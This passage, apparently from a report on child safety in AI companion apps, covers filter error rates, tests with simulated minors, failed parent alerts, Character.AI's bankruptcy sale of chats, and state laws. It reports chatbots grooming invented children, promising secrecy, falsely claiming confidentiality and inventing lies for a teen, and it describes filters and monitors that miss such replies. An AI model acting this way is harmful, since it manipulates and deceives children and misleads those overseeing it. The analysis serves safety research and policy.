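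According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A minimum standard is practical for raters because they only have to identify breaches. But training a model on their labels gives it no signal to avoid behaviour that the standard merely permits.

Some of Meta's rules allowed replies that should have been prohibited, and the difficulty of defining romance does not excuse that. The examples of permitted replies included calling an eight-year-old a "work of art", according to The Decoder (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. It called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent" with its policies, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. In a letter published by his office, Senator Markey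 called it "inexplicable" that such a passage was ever included.

Meta's contractors had new guidelines by late September, which Business Insider obtained. According to TechBriefly's summary (2025), the guidelines prohibit romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and prohibit giving minors advice about intimacy. The ban on romantic role play is easier to apply because nobody has to judge how far a romance has gone.

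The stricter rules also have hard cases. A 14-year-old learning Juliet's lines needs someone to play Romeo. A 16-year-old who asks how to tell her boyfriend she wants to slow down is asking for advice about intimacy, and many parents would want her to get a sensible answer.

### When the model changes

The same content rule can give different results when a company updates its model or the classifier that screens replies. Suppose a girl asks her vampire companion for an excuse for coming home late. In March, it advises her to tell the truth. In April, after the company installs a new model, it invents a flat tyre, although the rule and the character description have not changed. If the old classifier scored that excuse at 0.55 and a new version scores it at 0.45, a filter that blocks scores above 0.5 now lets it through.

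Newer models are not always safer for children. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, a project that measures how AI products treat children. GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scores fell by about 11 points over three consecutive Grok releases. Anthropic's models improved steadily, so a decline is avoidable. All these companies have since released newer models, and a companion app that adopts one would need to repeat its safety tests even if its own rules stayed the same.

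### Checking single messages or whole conversations

A filter that receives the whole conversation can catch the vampire's gradual slide into excuses, but it has much more text to process. If it starts again from the beginning after every exchange (one message and one reply), the total over *n* exchanges is

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

For a conversation of 200 exchanges of equal length, the options compare as follows.

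| What the filter receives | Exchanges processed in total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each new exchange alone | 200 | No earlier context |
| The latest 20 exchanges, every time | 3,810 | Misses older warning signs |
| The whole conversation, every time | 20,100 | About 100 times the text of the first option |
| The whole conversation, after every 20th exchange | 1,100 | Up to 19 exchanges may pass before a check |

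Software can reuse some of its earlier calculations, so the real difference in computation may be smaller. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a quick check, since delays shortened conversations in Chai's experiment. A company could show the reply at once and check it afterwards, but by then the user may have read it.

Checking more of the conversation can also cause errors. A murder scene from an hour earlier may raise the risk score of a question about kitchen knives for a cookery class. In a long conversation, one worrying sentence may barely change the overall score. A reasonable compromise is to run a fast check on every reply and a slower check on the conversation at intervals, or whenever the fast check gives a borderline score.

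Tests of single messages don't reliably show how a chatbot will behave in a conversation. Wang and colleagues gave 13 openly available models 715 single questions and 100 conversations with four user messages each. InternLM2.5-20B scored highest on the single questions, but GLM-4-32B did best in the conversations. Even so, GLM-4-32B gave partly or clearly dangerous help in six of the ten conversations in which the user first built a relationship with the chatbot and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. Ten conversations are too few for a precise rate, and these models are now old. The result still matters for AI companions because their users often have such a relationship with the chatbot from the start.

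### How small error rates add up

A filter that misses only 1% of prohibited replies sounds reliable. If each miss is independent of the others, the filter has a 99% chance of catching one prohibited reply and a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of catching two. The chance that it misses at least one in 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A filter that catches 99% of prohibited replies will miss, on average, two out of 200. If the model drafts 200 replies and only four break the rules, the chance that the filter misses at least one is about 4% (1 − 0.99⁴). A teenager who mostly asks about homework may therefore go years without receiving a prohibited reply, while someone in a long romantic role play may receive one within days.

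Wrong blocks add up too. If the filter blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, the chance that it blocks at least one in 300 is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

An enthusiastic user can send 300 messages in a weekend. A filter that correctly allows 99.5% of harmless messages will still wrongly block at least one from most such users.

In practice, errors tend to cluster. A filter that does not recognise a slang word will miss it every time, and a scene that has already passed the filter will often continue to pass. The table below assumes 100 users whose personas each generate 200 prohibited replies. In every row, the filter misses 200 of these 20,000 drafts, or 1%.

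| Miss rate | Users who receive at least one prohibited reply | Average number each of them receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 87 | 2.3 |
| 0.2% for 95 users, 16.2% for the other 5 | 36 | 5.5 |
| 0% for 95 users, 20% for the other 5 | 5 | 40 |

When errors cluster, fewer users encounter any, but those who do encounter far more of them. If a company publishes only the 1% average, readers can't tell which of these situations applies. Wrong blocks can cluster too. If nearly all of them affect people who write murder mysteries, most users will think the filter works well, but the mystery writers may find the app unusable.

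*Beyond Her* gives some evidence that risky content is less predictable for vulnerable users. In the study, 102 adults chatted with role-play companions for a week on a platform the researchers built. The timing and duration of flagged content varied more among participants with problems such as depression, loneliness or social anxiety than among the healthier group. An average error rate may therefore be least informative for these vulnerable users.

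### Outside tests with simulated minors

Advocacy groups have tested companion apps by posing as children. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI the group ran with Heat Initiative, another American campaign group. Adult researchers created accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten popular characters to suit each child's interests. They spent 15 minutes with each of the 50 characters and continued with the 26 that offered ideas and asked questions of their own.

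In about 50 hours, the researchers recorded 669 replies with harmful content, or one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 involved emotional manipulation. The rest involved violence or self-harm (98), mental health risks (58), and racism or hate speech (44).

These failures came from the model and the filters, not from poor age checks. The accounts were registered to minors, and the researchers stated each child's age in the first five minutes of the chat.

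The transcripts also show both kinds of filter error. In one chat, a 34-year-old teacher character moved from a drawing lesson to a shared secret and then to a declaration of love, although the invented child had said she was 12. The filter stopped a later reply but none of the steps that led to it. In another chat, a "therapist" character asked an invented 13-year-old her age, and the filter blocked her answer, "13", so the chatbot did not receive information that should have made its next reply more careful.

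ParentsTogether Action does not report how many harmless replies the characters gave, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the test. The researchers also raised sensitive topics in some chats and dropped the less talkative characters. Their results are strong evidence that serious failures were easy to find on accounts registered to minors, but they do not show how often an ordinary teenager would have encountered one. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors about two months after the report came out.

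Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (April 2025) rated Character.AI's risk to minors "unacceptable". The service refused many sexual prompts from accounts modelled on teenagers, but testers still obtained sexual content. Some testers found that voice conversations seemed to have none of the safeguards of typed chat, even though the app saved the spoken words as text in the same window. The same sentence could therefore get a different result when spoken than when typed.

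In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that the general assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. In a separate assessment, it found that Meta AI joined in planning dangerous activities while dismissing legitimate requests for support. Simply making Meta AI's filter stricter or more lenient would have reduced one of these errors but increased the other.

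These assessments describe what testers found but give few figures for how often it occurred. According to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, the institute that now runs them receives industry funding, including from the makers of some products it evaluates, but keeps full editorial control.

KORA has since tested 11 apps, including Character.AI, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI, with a method that allows comparisons. One language model played children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, and a second graded the conversations. KORA ran four conversations with each app on each of 26 risks, or 1,144 in total, and 47% of the conversations received a failing grade, according to its report *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*.

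Most of the 11 apps handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse and hate speech well. They did worse on manipulation, attachment and privacy, where individual sentences often look innocent. Seven coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Character.AI promised a lonely 10-year-old that it would never leave and would keep her secret. The apps that flattered the child least tended to be the safest.

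Four conversations are too few to judge how an app handles any one risk, since an app that fails half of such conversations would still pass all four about 6% of the time. KORA also set up a child's account only where sign-up required it, so some of the failures may reflect adult settings. The test therefore does not directly repeat the one by ParentsTogether Action, but it shows that similar failures remained in apps that children can reach.

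### Benchmarks for child safety

A benchmark tests many models on the same questions or scenarios, usually without the filters a companion app would add. Early benchmarks for children relied on single questions. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and Afroogh, 2025) used 200 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, for children aged 7 to 12 and adolescents aged 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (2025) divided its prompts into three age groups. In *CAREBench* (2026), models had persistent difficulty with relationships and dependency, and the paper acknowledges that single questions miss risks that emerge gradually.

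Newer benchmarks use a language model to play the child and respond to what the chatbot writes. This makes longer conversations possible, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated child is. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), people rated 100 questions from a simulated 7- to 11-year-old. They judged 70 to be clearly childlike, 26 slightly off and 4 not childlike at all.

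The most useful evidence on recent models comes from *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios on topics such as self-harm, medication and attachment to a chatbot, and the researchers expanded these into 983 versions. A language model played a teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Another model scored the 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

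The researchers ran the scenarios once without a system prompt and once with a prompt written for teenagers. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included instructions to put safety first, avoid romantic role play and discourage emotional dependence.

| Share of scenarios failed | No system prompt | Teen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
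| Romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked well against behaviour it named but did not change how often chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk. An instruction to avoid romance specifies what the model should leave out, but the model still has to recognise that "I can't face tomorrow" may be a warning. Mock and colleagues found that some chatbots' saved reasoning often included a warning sign from the teenager's first message without identifying it as a risk.

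Without the prompt, the chatbots' failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two companion apps with identical rules could therefore give very different results if they use different models.

These rates are higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. In conversations where the teenager accepted an offer of outside help, for example, the failure rate across all criteria was 19.9% without the prompt and 12.7% with it. The 87% for the filter also counts at least one error over several attempts.

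The study also shows how much the results depend on the user's response. The researchers copied conversations at the point where the chatbot had set a limit, then continued each copy with the same model but a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back instead of accepting the limit, the chatbot's rate of giving a mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 with it. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it.

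Even clinicians and the scoring model did not always agree. On 30 conversations, the model matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of judgements, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on whether the chatbot's reply was good enough was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic, and 20 exchanges are few compared with months of companionship.

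Herlin also found that all 32 of KORA's models did better when told they were talking to a child of a particular age, by 26 points on average. A 15-year-old whom an age check mistakes for an adult would miss out on this improvement.

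## What private conversations hide from parents, moderators and researchers

When a filter misses a dangerous post on a social network, other people may still report it. If 300 people read the post and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An AI companion's reply has only one reader, so on the same assumption the chance is 1%. That reader may also worry that reporting the reply would lead to losing the character.

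| Who | What they normally see of a one-to-one chat |
|---|---|
| The user | Every message, but not the system prompt or the filters' scores |
| Parents | Nothing, unless the teenager shows them or a parental control gives a summary |
| The company's software | Every message, if the chat runs on the company's servers |
| The company's staff | Mainly chats that someone reported or software flagged |
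| Researchers | What users post publicly, share with them or describe in surveys |
| Courts and regulators | What they order the company to hand over, if it still exists |

The company that runs the app often has the only complete copy of a conversation. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

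Personas sometimes tell users that nobody else will see the chat. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a Character.AI "therapist" that told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A language model produces such a line because a therapist might say it. The line isn't based on the company's privacy policy, but a 14-year-old may not know that.

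### How many young people tell someone

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on secrecy. This survey, cited earlier and published in JAMA Pediatrics, covered 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of the 19.2% who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult; some had told both a friend and an adult. The trusted adults included teachers and doctors as well as parents, so at most about one in six of these users had told a parent.

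These percentages come from about 184 users, so the 63.3% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Only 106 users were under 18, and 23 were under 15. The researchers found no significant difference in secrecy between age groups, but with so few young users they could have missed a large one. Minors also needed consent from an adult in their household to take part, which may have kept out some teenagers with more to hide.

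Users who don't tell anyone about the chatbot may still tell someone about the problem they discuss with it. In the same data, 54 of the 184 users had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months, but they were no more likely than the others to have told anyone about the chatbot. A doctor may be treating a girl for anxiety without knowing that she also asks a chatbot for advice about it every night.

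Use also seems to have grown faster than the paper suggests. McBain and colleagues compare their 19.2% with 13.1% in an earlier survey, which they date to 2024, but *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, their report on that survey, dates it to February and March 2025. The increase therefore took about nine months, though the surveys worded their questions slightly differently.

### Parental controls

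Parental controls let parents set limits and, on some services, receive a summary of their child's use. In 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that gave parents a teenager's average time on the service, the characters the teenager talked to most and the time spent with each, but not the messages. ChatGPT's controls don't normally let parents read chats either.

A summary of how long a teenager spends on an app is a poor guide to risk, because a teenager who uses it for only ten minutes a day can still be strongly attached to a persona. The summary also covers only the account the parent knows about.

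Even a list of characters can reveal private information. If a boy's most frequent companion is a boyfriend persona, his parents may learn from the weekly email that he is gay before he is ready to tell them. In eSafety's Australian survey, teenagers who were not heterosexual or were still working out their sexuality were among the most likely to have used a companion, so this would not be rare.

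Some families install monitoring software that records everything on the screen. It captures far more than a summary does, including the AI companion's messages, but it leaves the teenager with no private place to ask a question. It can also show a violent parent that the child has been asking for help.

### Alerts for signs of crisis

Alerts are a compromise because parents learn of a chat only when it seems dangerous. Software scores the conversation for signs of self-harm or suicide, a person may review the result, and the service then notifies the parent. OpenAI promised such notifications when it announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

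That autumn, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parent alerts. Its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no parent received an alert, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. One tester posed as a 13-year-old who had hurt herself and wanted to do worse. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that no alert followed her 15-minute chat, a 30-minute chat on another account about making a plan to die, or chats that went on for an hour.

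Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two parent alerts across 450 prompts. The two results are compatible if both alerts came from accounts that were not new. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links accounts.

A conversation contains many prompts and needs only one alert, so two alerts in 450 prompts cannot be read as a 99.6% miss rate for emergencies. The result for the 12 new accounts, none of which triggered an alert, is easier to interpret. If each account had independently had a 22% chance of triggering one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The true rate for such chats could therefore be as high as about one in five, but a rate of 80% or 90% is very hard to reconcile with the test.

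The testers were adults using new accounts, and the system may work better once it has some history. But a parent who links an account because of a sudden worry will also have a newly linked account, and may take the silence that follows as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A company has a reason to send alerts only when the signs of danger are strong. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a million teenagers have linked accounts and that 1,000 of them are in acute danger in a given month. If the software catches 80% of these teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. About 12 families would be frightened needlessly for each family that got a real warning, and many parents would soon stop taking alerts seriously. Human reviewers can remove some of the false alerts, but review causes delay and means that a stranger reads the chat.

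Correct alerts can also do harm. Suppose the girl who failed her resit meant it literally when she wrote that her father would kill her. She tells the vampire that her father hits her and that she has thought about dying. The software correctly detects a suicide risk and notifies the parent on the account, who is her father. A school counsellor who heard the same story could call child protection services instead. The software would first have to recognise the violence, and the company has no reliable way of knowing which parents are safe to contact.

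Alerting parents could also harm a boy who is in despair because he is gay and his family would throw him out if they knew. The service could tell them only that he may be in danger, but they will probably ask him why or search his phone. It could let teenagers choose another adult to be alerted, such as an aunt or a teacher, and offer a crisis line first. An abusive parent who controls the settings might remove that adult, so the teenager would have to control that choice.

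Teenagers who know about alerts may also choose their words more carefully, or discuss the subject on an account without alerts. Some would then lose the only place where they had been willing to talk about it. No study described here has measured how often this happens.

### Scanning and human review

Only automated scanning can cover every chat on a service. With access to weeks of messages, it can detect a change that would not be visible in one evening's chat. But it still has to recognise the signs, and the chatbots in Mock and colleagues' tests missed indirect signs of suicide risk in about half of the scenarios.

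Scanning also creates new private information. Character.AI assigned internal risk scores to users it flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). A score could help a moderator find a suicidal teenager quickly, but it is also a short, searchable record suggesting that a named 15-year-old might be suicidal, and it can remain for years after the crisis.

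An under-18 filter that scans for sexual content can block messages from the minors it is meant to protect. A girl who describes sexual abuse by a relative uses many of the same words as someone writing a sexual role-play, so the filter may block her message and show her a warning about the rules when she is trying to tell someone. It can also block questions about contraception or sexuality.

Human reviewers are better than software at telling a disclosure from a role-play, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the chats. Character.AI had 16 moderators in late 2025. In October 2026, it had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). If only a tenth of them were active on a given day, they would produce 2.4 million hours of chat. Sixteen people who could each skim an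 hour of chat in a minute would get through 7,680 hours in an eight-hour shift, or 0.3% of that day's chat. Reviewers therefore read almost only the chats that software selects, and will rarely find what it misses.

Review means that a stranger, perhaps a contractor in another country, reads what a minor told a character in confidence. If the reviewer decides she is in danger, the next step may be a call to the police, which can save a life but can also bring officers to her door over a fictional scene.

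### Audits and research

Outsiders can test a service with invented users, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, without reading anyone's chats. But an auditor needs the company's records to learn how often real teenagers encounter the failures these tests find.

An auditor who reads only the chats that moderation software flagged can find false alarms, but not the dangerous chats the software missed. To find those, the auditor has to read a random sample of the chats it passed, and misses may be rare. If one passed chat in 10,000 contains a serious danger, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The auditor would need to read about 30,000 chats to have a 95% chance, and nearly all of them would be harmless, private conversations. A language model could do most of the reading, but it might miss the same kinds of danger as the software under audit.

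Companies can also publish their own figures. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Such a report can draw on every chat, but the company chooses what to count. Child-safety experts want OpenAI to prove it can be trusted before products such as ChatGPT for Teens "get a pass", in the words of *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026).

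Researchers have few ways to see private chats. European Union law gives approved researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but Character.AI is too small to qualify, with about 12 million worldwide. Users can instead export their chats and donate them, and Chen and Hiniker obtained parts of 13 people's chat histories this way. Donation respects users' wishes, but it leaves out whatever they choose not to share. Most studies of minors also need a parent's signature, and a boy who hides his chats from his parents is unlikely to ask them to sign a form about those chats, so secret conversations are the most likely to be missing.

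### Chats on a user's own device

Anyone can download an openly available language model, install a free program to run it and paste in a character description. The model then writes the character's replies on the user's own computer, even without an internet connection. No company receives the messages, so none can filter them, send an alert or hand them over under a court order.

A downloaded model retains its developers' safety training, but users can choose a version that someone has retrained to refuse nothing. They can also write their own system prompt and remove any of the program's filters. An age check on the download page would affect only the first download, because people can copy the file.

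Parents may see more in this case than with a companion app. The program often saves the conversation as an ordinary file, which anyone who can use the computer may be able to open. A device's parental controls can also block the program or limit the hours it can be used. But parents first have to recognise what the program is.

Running a model on a personal device takes some technical skill and, for good results, fairly powerful hardware, so far fewer minors probably do it than use a companion app. Nobody can count them from company data. Some character sites offer a middle option by letting users connect a model from another provider. The site stores the character while the provider processes the messages, and each company may assume that the other is checking the messages.

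Local chats also have a real advantage for a teenager with something private to ask, because no company can leak or sell them.

### Character.AI's stored chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure in which a company deals with its debts under court supervision and may sell its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that its privacy practices had not changed and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. If it found no suitable buyer, it would shut the platform down.

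The company's assets included the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them in the names of minors. Hong reports that the proposed sale also covered internet addresses, location-related data and the risk scores of flagged users.

The U.S. Trustee, who supervises bankruptcies for the Justice Department, asked the court on 27 October for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on what personal data a company may sell and on what terms. The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for one too, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

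The dispute was about the company's privacy policy, because US bankruptcy law generally calls for an ombudsman when a sale would break such a policy. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer. Smalley reports that the Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that a chatbot had told users it was a "confidential space". On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

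The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November and set Character.AI's auction for 1 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney had already offered $20 million to license some of the technology, without any chats, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. The company chose an opening bid of $10 million for the app and its user data. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day. The judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

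Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). In late November, 42 attorneys general objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of chats that users had written as minors or that contained sensitive data. The court has since ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

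Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, Character.AI announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI says the deal is not a sale of data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the platform running and users will keep their characters and chat histories. It also promises not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. The court still has to approve the deal and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

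Leaving out minors' accounts is a large concession, but it protects only the minors the company knows about. If a 15-year-old gave a false birth date and the age model missed her, her account is listed as an adult's and will go to the buyer with everything she wrote. It is also unclear what will happen to the chats of someone who confided in a persona at 16 and has since turned 18. The attorneys general wanted to protect such chats based on the user's age when they wrote them, while the company's promise refers to users who are under 18.

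The sale also includes the AI models, and Character.AI trained its models on past conversations. Leaving an account out of the sale does not remove what a model has already learned from that account's chats. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether the company had the right to use the data.

### Keeping logs or deleting them

The public knows what a persona wrote to Sewell Setzer III before his death because the messages survived. Parents, courts and auditors need such records, and software can't detect that a user is getting worse without some chat history. KQED reports that 46 states and territories are investigating Character.AI. If the company deleted minors' chats, it would protect those users from a future sale or leak, but it could also destroy evidence of how its personas affected them.

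Every stored chat is a risk for as long as it exists, whatever the company intended when saving it. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, described bankruptcy as a way to escape all privacy obligations "free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. The court's decision to bring in an ombudsman suggests that her claim is too strong, but users had no say in whether their chats were put up for sale.

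Limiting how long a service keeps messages greatly reduces the risk of storing them. A teenager who exchanges 100 messages a day for two years produces 73,000 messages. If the service deletes each one after 30 days, it never holds more than 3,000 of them, or about 4% of the total. Software can still detect most short-term changes within that window, but a mother who learns of the chats three months later will find that the messages from the weeks she most wants to understand have been deleted.

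If a service deleted ordinary chats and kept only those its software flagged, it would lose the evidence of dangers the software missed, and would look safer in a later audit than it had been. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged chats would correct this bias. But even with names removed, a chat could still identify the user if it mentions a school, a sister's illness and the date of a maths resit.

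A service could also keep a character's long-term memories on the user's phone. The model needs them only when it writes a reply, so the app could send them with each message and have the server delete them afterwards. The character would still remember, for example, that the user was resitting an exam, and the company would have far less personal data to sell if it went bankrupt. The user could choose to show the record to a lawyer or counsellor. But losing the phone would also mean losing the character's memory of the user, and anyone who could unlock the phone could read the whole record.

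The court could appoint an independent custodian to hold the minors' chats that Character.AI would withhold from the buyer. The custodian would keep them under seal until the investigations end, then delete them. Former users could ask for a copy of their chats or for earlier deletion.

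## Teen versions, bans and the laws behind them

A filter acts on one reply at a time. Companies and legislators can also limit minors' overall use of a chatbot by giving them a restricted version, removing open-ended chat or keeping them off the product. These measures would affect the 15-year-old with the vampire persona very differently.

| Approach | Example | What she could still do |
|---|---|---|
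| Restricted version | ChatGPT for Teens | Ask for a vampire story, without romance or any hint that the chatbot misses her |
| No open-ended chat | Character.AI since November 2025 | Steer a vampire story by making choices, but not tell the vampire about her exam |
| Exclusion | Adults-only apps such as Replika | Nothing, if the age check works |

The more an app restricts minors, the more reason they have to lie about their age, and the more an adult loses if the check mistakes him for a minor. Banning minors therefore requires the most accurate age checks, but companies have the same imperfect checks whichever approach they choose.

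### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Much of it concerns schoolwork. Study Mode asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, and a reminder appears when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework. Parents with a linked account can set Quiet Hours, and either they or the teenager can choose times when Study Mode is on by default.

OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT talks to minors, following its principles for under-18 users. These are part of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI says it prioritises teenagers' safety, points them towards support offline, aims to "treat teens like teens" and is open about what its models are meant to do. Under the current principles, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a minor, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.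 MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) says the rule on feelings is meant to discourage users from forming a relationship with the chatbot.

Fiction makes that rule harder to apply. A 16-year-old writing a play might ask ChatGPT to speak as a grieving widow. A sensible reading of the rule would allow this, because the feelings belong to the character. But the same reading would allow a persona to say "I missed you" every evening in an open-ended role play.

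The headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, is more absolute than OpenAI's announcement, which promises "age-appropriate" protections in areas such as self-harm. The difference matters because a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all could do little to help a teenager who had just mentioned it.

If the tests by Mock and colleagues are a guide, a restricted version will be better at preventing behaviour that its rules name, such as romance, than at catching hints of suicide risk. OpenAI now publishes results of its own under-18 tests. It lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content as test areas, but not emotional dependence, which is the main worry about companions.

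### Character.AI and Meta remove the characters

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It capped their chats at two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. It offered Stories instead, in which the user picks characters and a premise and makes choices as the plot unfolds.

Stories changes the kind of immersion more than the amount. A teenager can still spend an evening absorbed in a detective plot, but she can no longer tell a vampire character that her father is angry, so she has fewer reasons to become attached to him. The temporary cap did not help teenagers who were attached to a character but visited only briefly. They then lost the character all at once, with less than four weeks' notice.

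Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), he alleges that Stories still lets minors set up scenes with "explicit and romantic relationships and violence", and that children can easily return to open-ended chat by entering a false birth date.

The first allegation, if true, points to a failure of the content filter, and the second to a failure of the age check. Character.AI had said it would use a model of users' behaviour to identify minors. This seems to contradict the second allegation, but both could be true, because such a model has little data on a new account. The complaint makes these allegations in one paragraph, without figures, and they remain unproven.

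No one knows how many teenagers moved to another app, lied about their age or simply stopped. Character.AI seems to have shrunk. Kentucky's complaint cited a statistics website's figure of more than 20 million monthly users, while Smalley reported about 12 million in October 2026. Minors held about a tenth of its American accounts. If their share was similar worldwide, losing every minor would account for only about 2 million of the 8 million lost users. The two totals may also have been counted differently.

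The number of minors distressed at losing a character is also unknown. The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied describe a panic attack when the site went down and grief over an update, so the closure probably distressed some users. A gradual wind-down, a chance to save old chats and a link to human support would cost a company little.

Meta took a similar step. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters on all its apps until a new version was ready. Its general assistant, Meta AI, stayed available. Teenagers can ask an assistant to play the same kinds of characters, so removing the ready-made ones achieves little unless the assistant has limits too.

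### What the laws require

Twelve American states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York have gone furthest, though the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) take different approaches. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would go further by banning AI companions for minors nationwide, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from its sponsor's office.

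| | California, SB 243 | New York, S 9051-B | GUARD Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs | Generative AI that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" | AI companions; some duties apply to all AI chatbots |
| Main duties | For everyone, a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For known minors, a notice that the chatbot is AI, a reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content | No "unsafe" features for minors, from a list of 12 | No AI companions for minors. Chatbots must disclose that they are neither human nor professionals |
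| Age check | None required | Required before a user gets any of the 12 features | Age verification |
| Penalty | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $25,000 per violation, in a case brought by the attorney general | Criminal penalties if a chatbot engages in sexual conduct with minors or urges them to harm themselves or others |
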